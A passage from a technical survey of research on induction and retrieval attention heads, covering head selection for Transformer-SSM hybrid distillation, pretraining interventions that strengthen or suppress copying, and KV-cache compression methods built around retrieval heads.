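2. An aggregate head in a later layer, at the word "Answer:", attends mostly to the line break of the right option and carries over what the model needs to output "B".

The two steps resemble those in token induction, where an earlier head also writes information at a position for a later head to use. Lieberum and colleagues described both steps in a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, but only for multiple-choice questions. Bick and colleagues found that the same heads also help look up a value in a dictionary in the prompt.

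Their most striking result comes from a version of Llama-3.1-8B cut down to its first 18 layers, with only one head left in each of the last two. This model still scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU. Without the gather head it scored 24.4 per cent, and without the aggregate head 25.6, both about chance, while its score on knowledge tasks stayed at 39 per cent. The full model has more redundancy. Disabling the gather head lowered its accuracy on dictionaries with 20 entries from 85.6 to 76 per cent, and disabling the aggregate head lowered it to 62.

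SSMs develop the same two steps, but their equivalent of an attention pattern is blurred and spills over onto neighbouring tokens. To test whether this explains their low scores, Bick and colleagues trained each layer of an SSM to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The assembled model scored 33 per cent on MMLU, against 67 for the original. They then put back original layers one at a time, with no further training. Most made no difference or lowered the score, but the layer with the strongest aggregate heads raised it to 50. Putting back only one head from that layer raised the score to 44, and adding a second brought it to 50. The other layers are a reasonable control, and the comparison suggests that a good part of the gap comes from very few heads.

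### Keeping ten heads out of 512

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, turned this into a method for building models. Distillation means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Their teacher was Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, and they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the teacher a list of made-up key-value pairs, such as "scallops:84", and asked for the value of one key. They disabled each of the 512 heads in turn and ranked them by how far accuracy fell.
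2. They kept the top heads with their weights unchanged and replaced all others with recurrent heads of the Mamba type. Some layers ended up with up to three attention heads, and others with none.
3. They rescaled the output of the attention heads to the mean and spread of the recurrent heads' output, so that the layer could combine them.
4. They trained the recurrent heads to make each layer's output match the teacher's, then trained the whole student to match the teacher's predictions. The training took 12 billion tokens.

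They tested the students on five tasks that depend on retrieval: MMLU, mathematical word problems (GSM8K), extracting facts from web pages (SWDE), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), and the key-value task itself. A student with no attention heads reached 49.2 per cent of the teacher's average score. Five heads raised this to 88.3 per cent and ten heads to 95.0. Further heads added little, and a student with all 512 heads, trained in the same way, reached 98.2. On tasks that need knowledge but little retrieval, the student with no attention heads equalled the teacher. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where ten of its 336 heads raised the student's score from 52.1 to 96.4 per cent of the teacher's.

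The average somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes the task used to select the heads, on which the Llama student rose from 13.2 to 99.0 per cent. Without that task, the student rose from about 66 to 93 per cent of the teacher's score. This is still a large recovery from ten heads, but most of it comes from web-page extraction, which rose from 27.7 to 71.1 per cent. MMLU rose only from 39.2 to 42.1, compared with 46.0 for the teacher.

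Hybrids usually keep whole layers of attention at fixed intervals. Bick and colleagues also trained students of this kind, as well as "annealed" students, in which they replaced the attention layers in stages.

| Placement of attention in the student | Attention heads | Share of teacher's retrieval score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.2 |
| Top ten heads by ablation | 10 | 95.0 |
| Every fourth or fifth layer, five variants | 128 | 89.3 to 98.3 |
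| Every fifth layer, four variants | 96 | 82.1 to 95.5 |
| Annealed, 2 layers | 64 | 81.0 |
| Annealed, 4 layers | 128 | 92.6 |
| Annealed, 8 layers | 256 | 99.7 |

Whole layers can do slightly better than the ten heads, but they use about ten times as many heads, and the result depends on which layers are on the grid. The best choice of three layers was 4, 9 and 14. Layers 4 and 9 contain the two heads ranked highest by ablation, so the ranking also explains why some grids work better than others.

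### How much memory this saves

The teacher's key-value cache grows by 32 kilobytes per token. Ten attention heads need 2.5 kilobytes per token, since each stores a key and a value of 64 numbers at two bytes apiece. The cache shrinks only about thirteenfold, although there are about fifty times fewer attention heads, because the teacher's heads share keys and values in groups of four. The recurrent heads add a fixed amount of memory, whatever the length of the text. For 4,096 tokens, Bick and colleagues calculate a total of 11.0 megabytes, against 35.8 for a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers and 134.2 for the teacher. For 128 tokens, they calculate that the model needs a fifth of the memory of the other hybrid.

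These figures assume recurrent heads with a state size of 8, but the student that reached 95.0 per cent used 64. When Bick and colleagues tested the smaller size, they used 20 attention heads, and the share of the teacher's score fell from 95.8 to 90.0 per cent. With a state size of 64, their formula gives about 14.6 megabytes for ten heads at 4,096 tokens, still well under half of the other hybrid's total. At 128 tokens it gives about 4.4 megabytes, compared with 4.1 for the other hybrid, so the saving on short texts disappears.

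At state size 64, the recurrent heads of the student without attention hold about 4 megabytes. That is far more than a short dictionary requires, yet the student answered only 13.2 per cent of the key-value questions, so a shortage of space can't be the main reason SSMs copy poorly at this length. The blurred patterns that Bick and colleagues observed suggest instead that recurrent heads have trouble picking out one entry from the rest.

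### Would other heads have done as well?

Bick and colleagues did not train a student with ten randomly chosen heads, so their results do not show whether these ten heads help more than any other ten would. Many of the heads also have very similar scores. In the ablation test, accuracy was 6.1 per cent without the top-ranked head, 15.0 without the tenth and 18.1 without the fortieth. Chance may partly determine which heads fall just inside a cut-off at ten.

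In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on a similar method. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 heads, kept the original attention mechanism in a quarter of them and replaced the rest with a form of linear attention. They ranked the heads using activation patching on needle tests, followed by path patching, which measures how much an earlier head contributes through a later one. The table shows accuracy on needle tests for five ways of choosing the same number of heads. The harder version of the test contains several keys. The original model's normal limit is 32,000 tokens.

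| Choice of heads | One key, 16–32K tokens | One key, 64–256K | Several keys, 16–32K | Several keys, 64–256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 27.4 | 13.7 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.7 | 17.4 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Top-ranked within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 35.1 | 16.0 |
| Top-ranked across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 |

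Ranking heads across the whole model clearly beats choosing them at random. But when every layer keeps the same number of heads, knowing which heads matter helps only moderately on shorter texts and not at all on longer ones. Much of the advantage may therefore come from keeping more heads in the right layers. A control that kept as many heads in each layer as the best method did, but chose them at random, would settle this, but none of the five does that.

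Tan and colleagues also found that a designer can't tell from a list of critical heads how many to keep. By their threshold, only 29 heads were critical for retrieval. Yet when they kept the top 56, accuracy with one key fell from 98.7 to 81.4 per cent on the shorter texts and from 81.7 to 58.1 on the longer ones. Requiring at least one attention head in every layer raised these figures to 88.7 and 81.0. Keeping fewer than 56 heads without that requirement gave 89.1 on the shorter texts, so differences of several points between training runs may mean little. Bick and colleagues needed only 2 per cent of heads, but their training texts were only 2,048 tokens long, and longer texts probably need more heads.

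Ranking heads one at a time has a further weakness. It can miss dormant backup heads, as Gong and colleagues proved, and two heads with the same job may both get a high rank when one would do. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, make this objection to methods that score whole layers separately. They give each layer both kinds of attention and a gate α between 0 and 1:

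output = α · (full attention) + (1 − α) · (linear attention)

One method jointly trains the gates that control each layer's full attention, using synthetic retrieval texts and keeping all other weights frozen. The training penalises both departures from the original model's activations and the sum of the gates, so a layer keeps full attention only where the model needs it given what the other layers do. This reportedly produced better hybrids than scoring each layer separately. The same procedure could in principle choose individual heads instead of layers.

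Joint selection needs more data than ablation, but much less than some alternatives. Lan and colleagues used 20 million tokens; by their estimate, the method in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) needs 20 billion. The ranking by Tan and colleagues became stable after about six examples per task. Looking for the heads directly therefore has the practical advantage of needing little data.

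### What carries over to larger models

Nobody appears to have built a hybrid with more than about two billion parameters around individually selected heads. Cooper and colleagues note that hybrids with up to 50 billion parameters exist, but these combine whole layers. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) also selects by layer, keeping the layers that matter most for recall.

The best evidence about scale comes from the earlier experiments by Bick and colleagues. Disabling the 20 most important retrieval heads lowered MMLU from 60.3 to 32.2 per cent in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 68.1 to 38.1 per cent in one with 8 billion. Scores on knowledge tasks fell by less than four points in both. So the number of essential heads did not grow much with model size. That is encouraging, but the results of Tan and colleagues show that the essential heads may be too few to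 build a good hybrid. In the experiment at 8 billion parameters that restored heads, restoring two recovered only half of the lost MMLU score.

Bick and colleagues' method uses little interpretability. They chose their heads by a functional test, and step 1 does not require knowing which heads gather, which aggregate, or what any of them reads and writes. They needed to know from earlier research only that retrieval depends on few heads and that SSMs are bad at imitating them. This makes the method easy to apply to a new model, but the choice of heads depends on the test. Bick and colleagues warn that retrieval in several steps, where one looked-up fact leads to the next, may depend on heads that a simple dictionary task does not reveal. With a fuller account of the circuit, a designer could identify those heads before replacing them.

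## Pretraining experiments that strengthen or suppress copying

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. Designers of hybrid models choose which heads to keep after pretraining has produced them. Researchers can also change pretraining itself so that a model learns to copy more or less. This can test whether the formation of induction heads gives rise to an ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that no ablation of a finished model can show this. Olsson and colleagues' experiment with altered keys was an early test of this kind. Three more recent experiments change the training text or the loss, but not the architecture.

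### When induction heads form

Induction heads appear without any special training text, and at a fairly predictable time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N after which the heads start to form. It depends on the batch size B (how many texts the model processes for each update of its weights) and the context size C (how many tokens each text contains):

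N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of parameters made no significant difference. By this formula, doubling the batch size makes the heads form after about 23 per cent fewer updates, but 55 per cent more tokens.

The text also has to repeat itself enough. Aoyama and colleagues varied two quantities in artificial text that they sampled from English word-pair statistics. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text with some other token after them. Reliability is how often that same token follows again. Heads formed only above a boundary of roughly:

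reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

If one token in ten recurs in this way, the token that followed it before has to follow it again about 37 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred does, the figure rises to about 89 per cent.

Models that formed copying heads earlier were not always better. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size and kept the amount of training text fixed, the heads formed after fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. Batch size affects much else in training, so this is weak evidence about the heads.

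### Bi-Induct: adding text to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added text to the training data that a model can predict only by copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, generates snippets, each consisting of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. In a second version the repetition runs backwards, and a third version mixes the two. The probability of inserting a snippet before each natural text starts at 50 per cent and falls steadily to zero by the end of training.

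They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds, and compared them with models trained on natural text alone. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation. This comparison is demanding, and the right one, because the snippets replace natural text and have to be more useful than the text they replace.

The effect on induction heads depended on model size. At the two smaller sizes, Bi-Induct models had slightly more heads with a positive induction score than the natural-text models (5 against 3, and 8 against 7), and the heads appeared two or three layers nearer the input. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had higher early peaks and more such heads (12 against 6). The abstract's claim that Bi-Induct "reliably increases" induction activity is therefore true only of the smaller models. More snippets did not consistently produce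 more strong heads. In the smallest model, two heads scored above 0.5 without snippets, three when the snippet probability started at 25 or 50 per cent, and only one when it started at 100. Training on reversed snippets produced almost no backward copying.

Bi-Induct barely changed few-shot performance on 14 standard benchmarks. Its best version averaged 22.5 per cent against 22.7 for natural text in the smallest model, 23.9 against 23.6 in the middle one, and 24.3 against 24.2 in the largest. Scores this low, on a set with many multiple-choice tests, leave little room for any method to show an advantage. Sabry and Belz also tested the models on 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. The versions were comparable at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

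The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 21.8 to at least 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.17 and 0.06 nats.

### Eliciting a mechanism and depending on it

Sabry and Belz distinguish between eliciting a mechanism and making it "load-bearing". Training can produce heads that score highly on an induction test while the model performs its tasks mostly by other means. To measure how much each model depended on its induction heads, they disabled the highest-scoring head in every layer and retested the model on the simpler tasks. (They describe this as the top 2 per cent of each layer, but because they disabled at least one head per layer, it comes to between 4 and 8 per cent of all heads.) The table shows the percentage change in the average score, with the change from disabling the same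 number of random heads in brackets.

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With forward snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With backward snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With mixed snippets | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

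The natural-text model lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets cause several heads to learn copying early in training and that many of these remain as backups, whereas natural text concentrates copying in a few heads that the model needs.

The distinction is useful, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A gain of 17 per cent from disabling random heads is a sign of very noisy measurements. If we subtract the effect of random heads, the natural-text model with 0.5 billion parameters loses 10.4 points, which is less than the models with forward snippets (14.1) or mixed snippets (12.5). The ablation also did not exclude function vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt found to matter more for tasks like these. A small loss is also ambiguous, because a model with good backup heads may depend on copying just as heavily as one without them, as the community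 of 30 copying heads in GPT-2 small shows. Disabling progressively larger groups of heads would help to show whether a model can do without copying or has backup heads that preserve it.

### Mechanistic Data Attribution: finding the texts that form the heads

Random snippets are a crude way to encourage copying. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead looked for the natural texts that do most to form a given induction head. They estimate the influence of a training text z with this formula:

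influence(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the text z, and f measures how strongly the head promotes the right token on random repeated sequences. The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇f are the directions of change in the head's weights that would increase each quantity. H describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far training on z would move the weights in each direction. A text gets a high score if training on it would move the weights towards better copying. Calculating H exactly takes too much computation, so Chen and colleagues approximate it and consider only that head's weights.

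To check the estimates, they retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing up to 10 per cent of the texts, chosen for high estimated influence, delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, and duplicating those texts made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts had little effect.

The most influential texts were full of repetition: XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows, and gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". Simple repetition does not explain the whole effect, because control texts matched to them for repeated phrases and other properties worked less well. The heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues masked 95 per cent of the training texts during the critical period, so they did not depend on a few special texts.

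To make more such text, they then gave the 2,000 most influential texts for the 14-million-parameter model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new examples. Adding these examples raised the induction score at every model size.

| Pythia model | Source of patterns | Score without | Score with | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
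| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

Patterns from the smallest model worked better on the largest model than the largest model's own patterns did, so searching for influential texts can take little compute. But Chen and colleagues measured these scores at the end of the period in which induction heads form. In their experiments with natural texts, models with and without the intervention later converged to similar scores. The synthetic text therefore probably makes induction heads form sooner without making them stronger in the end.

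There is less evidence of a benefit for tasks. Loss on Wikipedia text and recall of facts did not measurably change, which is reassuring about side effects but is not an improvement. Chen and colleagues report that in-context learning rose and fell with the induction score, and they take this as causal evidence for Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis. However, they measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between early and late tokens of a text, which depends on induction heads much more than few-shot accuracy does.

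Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, achieve a similar degree of control with a different method. They estimate how each component of a model responds to small shifts in the training data, then invert that relationship to find the shift that would produce a desired change. In a model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to certain tokens made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

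### Hapax: taking copying out of the loss

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) instead removed most of the incentive to copy. Their method, Hapax, is named after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair of neighbouring tokens recurs in a text, the second token of the pair does not count towards the loss. The second time "the Dursleys" appears, for example, the name stays in the input, but the model is not trained to predict it after "the". This rule excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss, or 13.2 billion out of 41.7 billion.

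Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters in this way and compared it with one trained normally. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower. A stricter version, which also excludes near-identical tokens such as a word with and without a leading space, cut accuracy by 89 per cent but excluded more than half the training tokens. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the Hapax model.

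A model that loses a third of its training signal might copy badly just because it has learned less. To rule this out, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded from each text, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 for the normal model and 13.3 for the Hapax model. The Hapax model's poor copying therefore resulted from which tokens were excluded. It seems to have recovered some copying ability later in training, since it was further behind the normal model at this stage than at the end.

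Şahin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model that copies badly can still learn tasks from examples. They used 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of other countries. Each prompt contained five examples. In some tasks the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that rules this out. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

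| Type of task | Normal model | Hapax | Normal model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
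| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The two models are close overall when the answer may appear in the examples, and Hapax is ahead when it may not. But excluding the answer can itself put a model that copies at a disadvantage. One task, which asks what instrument a musician plays, has only four possible answers. If the right one is excluded, the five examples repeat the three wrong ones, and a model that tends to copy will almost certainly fail. The normal model's accuracy on this task fell from 23.9 per cent to zero. Grammar and translation are a fairer test, because exclusion hardly changes the scores there, and Hapax did better on both. It turned present-tense verbs into the past correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, against 55.3 for the normal model.

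Hapax's gains on grammar and translation may come from averaging the loss over the remaining tokens, which a model can't predict by copying, so that each counts for about 1.46 times as much. The random-masking control could have helped test this explanation, but it stopped at step 5,000, about a quarter of the way through training. It supports the claim about copying but doesn't show where the gains came from.

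The Hapax model did much worse than the normal model on tasks with the answer in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 17.1 per cent at picking the first of five listed words, and from 72.0 to 19.9 per cent at extracting a person's name from a sentence. After 5,000 steps, its loss on ordinary text was 3.76, against 2.67 for the normal model, which means it gave the right token about a third as much probability on average. But the normal model often got stuck repeating itself when it wrote freely. A language model used as a judge rated 84 per cent of the normal model's continuations as not fluent, and rated the Hapax model's continuations better. Hapax is a good experiment, but few people would want to use the resulting model.

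The main comparison comes from one training run per method. Runs with two more seeds showed the same patterns, though they used different hardware and a different numerical precision. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also showed these patterns. Hapax scored 25.2 per cent and the other model 23.0 with the answer allowed, and 30.3 and 18.4 respectively with it excluded. Accuracy on many tasks was still low, and larger models might rely on copying in ways that these tasks do not reveal.

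### The induction score as a training goal

Bi-Induct is designed to strengthen copying and Hapax to suppress it, and in neither case does few-shot performance follow the induction score. The clearest evidence from Bi-Induct comes from its two smaller models, where the score rose slightly but task performance did not improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had higher induction scores and did better on the simpler tasks, so that comparison can't show that a higher score is useless. Hapax provides stronger evidence because it changed copying much more, yet function vector heads and concept heads still formed.

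Hapax also undermines the measure used in Mechanistic Data Attribution, which would otherwise look like an exception. That measure, the drop in loss between early and late tokens, stayed near zero or turned negative in Hapax models, although they learned tasks from examples about as well as normal models. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that induction could not predict, the difference between Hapax and normal models disappeared. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that certain texts help a model learn to copy. Few-shot tests on the same models would show whether those texts also help it learn tasks from examples.

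Optimising the score directly is also risky. Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried penalising the attention pattern typical of induction heads. The score fell, but the model could still copy, because its heads learned to read the information from a position one token away. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3 in a model with 160 million parameters, and ended up with three times as many induction heads as in normal training. A high score can be misleading too. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the finished Hapax model made the right token less probable. Rewarding the attention pattern during training might produce more heads like these.

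A model still needs copying to quote a contract or extract a name, as the Hapax results show, but accuracy at those tasks is a better training target than copying itself. To make a model depend more on its induction heads, changing the training procedure may do more than adding text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* includes a model that gained layers by duplication during training, and most of its strongest induction heads were copies of early ones. These methods all act during pretraining, whereas RetMask, for example, uses retrieval heads to improve a model afterwards.

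### Installing the circuit by hand

A successful use of induction heads in pretraining would have to beat a random-head control, improve something other than the induction test score, help more than spending the same computation on ordinary text, and keep its advantage until the end of training. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting these criteria.

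They first trained a model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They then threw away its vocabulary, along with the layers that translate between tokens and vectors, and trained what was left on new English text. After 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.9, while a model that had started from random weights was at 88.4. To find out where this head start came from, they copied parts of the first model into a random one:

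- The first layer alone gave 14 per cent of the head start.
- The first layer with six random heads gave 37 per cent.
- The first layer with two previous-token heads and four induction heads gave 79 per cent.

The first layer matters because its feed-forward part writes a constant vector that the previous-token heads use to find the preceding position.

Finally, they built the circuit by hand in a random model, using a few measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. The resulting model reached a perplexity of 70.5, or 102 per cent of the head start. Knowledge of the circuit clearly produced a better language model here, at least for a while, and the random-head control rules out the explanation that any trained heads would have done as well.

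The advantage of English pretraining starts to shrink once models that begin with random weights form their own induction circuit, after 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, training first on strings of matching brackets, which produces no induction circuit, was better preparation than training first on English. An early advantage could matter for a language or specialist field with very little text. But even the smallest Bi-Induct model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, about six times as much text as 300 million words, and a model forms the circuit on its own long before that point.

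## Saving memory by keeping the full cache only for retrieval heads

Pretraining already gives large models their copying heads, and engineers can use these heads to save memory without changing any weights. The memory in question is the key-value cache, which grows with the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token adds:

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

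A text of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's weights.

Most heads attend mainly to recent tokens and to the first few tokens of the text, which are called attention sinks because they attract attention whatever they contain. Suppose that 64 of the model's 256 key-value heads keep their full caches, which together take 4 GiB. If each of the other 192 heads keeps only the first 64 and the last 256 tokens, their caches take 30 MiB in total, however long the text is. This shrinks the model's whole cache by about 75 per cent.

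Each key-value head in this model serves a group of four query heads, and the software can discard a key only if none of the four needs it. A few important query heads scattered across many groups can therefore force the software to keep much of the cache.

### RazorAttention and DuoAttention

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) took the idea for *RazorAttention* directly from interpretability research, citing Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads as their motivation. They give a model a random sequence of, for example, 2,500 tokens, repeated four times. They then rank its heads by induction score and by echo score, which measures attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token itself. The top 14 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 1 per cent by echo score keep the full cache.

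The retrieval heads, 15 per cent of the total, keep the full cache. The remaining heads keep only the first four tokens, a window of recent tokens and one "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of the dropped tokens' keys and values. The softmax counts this token once for each dropped token. The window covers a fifth of the text or 4,000 tokens, whichever is larger. A long text therefore needs 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32 of the original cache, which matches the reported saving of about 70 per cent. At 8,000 tokens the window covers half the text, so the saving is only 42.5 per cent.

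On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, the average score of Qwen1.5-7B fell only from 36.03 to 35.87. The model scored 34.16 with H2O, which discards tokens that have received little attention so far. Tang and colleagues also compared retrieval heads with random heads on one question-answering task, where the model scored 46.9 per cent with the full cache and 40.8 when all heads kept only recent tokens. Keeping the full cache for the retrieval heads raised the score to 45.5, while keeping it for random heads gave 40.7, so the whole benefit came from the choice of heads, at least on this task.

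In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) define a retrieval head by its effect instead of its attention pattern. A head counts if restricting it to the first and most recent tokens changes the model's output. They give every key-value head a gate that mixes full attention with attention to only those tokens. Lan and colleagues later used the same kind of gate to choose whole layers. To train the gates, Xiao, Tang and colleagues hide ten random passkeys of 32 words each in a long text and ask the model to repeat them. The rest of the training is much like Lan and colleagues', with departures from the original model measured on the passkeys. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates keep the full cache.

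| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value heads with full cache | 25% | 50% |
| Reduction in memory while writing | up to 2.55× | up to 1.67× |
| Speed-up in writing | up to 2.18× | up to 1.50× |
| Speed-up in reading the prompt | up to 1.73× | up to 1.63× |
| LongBench average, full cache | 37.52 | 40.08 |
| LongBench average, DuoAttention | 34.49 | 40.21 |
| Best other method with the same cache | 29.78 | 35.76 |

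Llama-3-8B has to keep the full cache for a larger share of its heads because its query heads share keys and values. Llama-2-7B lost 8 per cent of its score, which is more than the abstract's "minimal accuracy loss" suggests. Xiao and colleagues also fitted 3.3 million tokens on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, 6.4 times as many as the ordinary model allowed. Dropping half the heads' caches can account for at most a factor of two. The rest comes from quantisation, which stores weights and cache with fewer bits.

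### Heads for reasoning and heads for summarising

Repeating random words is not much like what people do with long documents. Later methods score heads on harder tasks and give each head cache space in proportion to its score, instead of choosing only between a full and a reduced cache. HeadKV, by Fu and colleagues, did this with questions that need both retrieval and reasoning.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, add that a head should lose points for attending to misleading text. One of their test passages gives the prices and operating systems of two laptops and asks which system comes on the cheaper one. They measure a head's attention to the facts that lead to the answer (W_R), to related facts that suggest a wrong answer (W_B), and to similar sentences about something else (W_D). The score is the harmonic mean of two ratios:

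W_R / (W_R + W_D) and W_R / (W_R + W_B)

A head with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 gets ratios of 0.8 and 0.5, which give a score of 0.62. It avoids distraction well but is as likely to follow the misleading fact as the right one.

In a model with 123 billion parameters, REAL with a budget of 128 tokens matched HeadKV with 4,096, which is the basis for the headline claim of 32 times less space. But REAL needed 4,096 tokens to match HeadKV with 8,192. Accuracy probably changes little over part of this range, so a small lead in accuracy corresponds to a large ratio between budgets.

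Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SGD-KV*, look for "summarization heads". They join several unrelated documents, ask the model how many there are, and have it list keywords for each. To score a head, they measure its attention from each keyword in the answer to the same word in the right document, take the highest value if the word occurs more than once, and average over keywords. Despite the name, this is close to the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues. Both scores credit a head for attending to the word that the model is copying, but they use different tasks.

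The table shows accuracy on a test in which the model must retrieve a particular passage from a long conversation. All methods except the first keep 25 per cent of the cache. AdaKV sets each head's budget by how concentrated its attention is, without using the head's role.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, 64K tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 64K | Qwen2.5-7B, 256K | Qwen2.5-7B, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 46.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 43.3 |
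| AdaKV | 12.5 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| DuoAttention | 28.4 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 24.7 |
| HeadKV | 34.9 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 28.9 |
| SGD-KV | 40.1 | 85.1 | 83.3 | 34.2 |

SGD-KV does best on the longest texts, but it scores 5 to 10 points below the full cache, so the claim that it does not compromise accuracy is too strong. On the ETHIC benchmark, Liu and colleagues' method beats HeadKV by less than half a point on both models, although summarization heads should help most there because the tasks draw on much of the text.

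### When the questions come later

SGD-KV normally processes the question before choosing which tokens to keep. When Liu and colleagues withheld the question at 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 87.2 to 77.6 per cent. Replacing the question with a fixed prompt asking for keywords brought accuracy back up to 84.0 per cent. These results matter for anyone who loads a document once and asks many questions about it.

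Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, use retrieval heads to search documents in this situation. They find 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how strongly the words of a question attend to its answer. For each document they store only compressed keys from the 14 key-value heads that serve those 16. This takes 448 bytes per token, or 56 MiB for the text that needed 16 GiB above. When a question arrives, the model first reads it without the document. The 16 heads then score every position in the document, and the model rereads the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens before it answers.

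With eight questions per document, HeadMem scored 72.1 on texts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 69.4 for the full cache. Four methods that compressed the cache to 2,048 entries in advance scored between 6.9 and 10.3. At 32,000 tokens the full cache was clearly better, scoring 83.8 against HeadMem's 74.0. BM25, an old search formula that counts shared words, is an alternative to using retrieval heads. At 128,000 tokens it scored 66.0 on Llama, and on Qwen2.5-7B it scored higher than HeadMem (62.4 against 60.9). Combining the two methods by adding their scores worked better than either alone on both models (73.9 on Llama and 68.2 on Qwen).

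Ma and colleagues provide one of the better random-head controls. On texts of 32,000 tokens, disabling the 16 heads lowered Llama's score with the full cache from 82.5 to 54.4, while disabling random sets of heads from the same layers gave a median of 79.3 across 23 sets. In Llama these heads behave like token induction heads, while in Qwen2.5 they attend to the matching word itself, like the echo heads of RazorAttention. In both models they look up the question's words, which limits them. When an answer depended on a chain of five statements, HeadMem never retrieved all five. When the researchers put the missing statements into the 2,048 tokens by hand, the score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8.

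### Heads that change while the model writes

Choosing heads once per model assumes that the same heads stay important. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding random identifiers in long texts and checking every head at every generated token. A head counted as active at a step if its strongest attention fell on the token being copied, which is Wu and colleagues' criterion. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at some point. On average, only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both.

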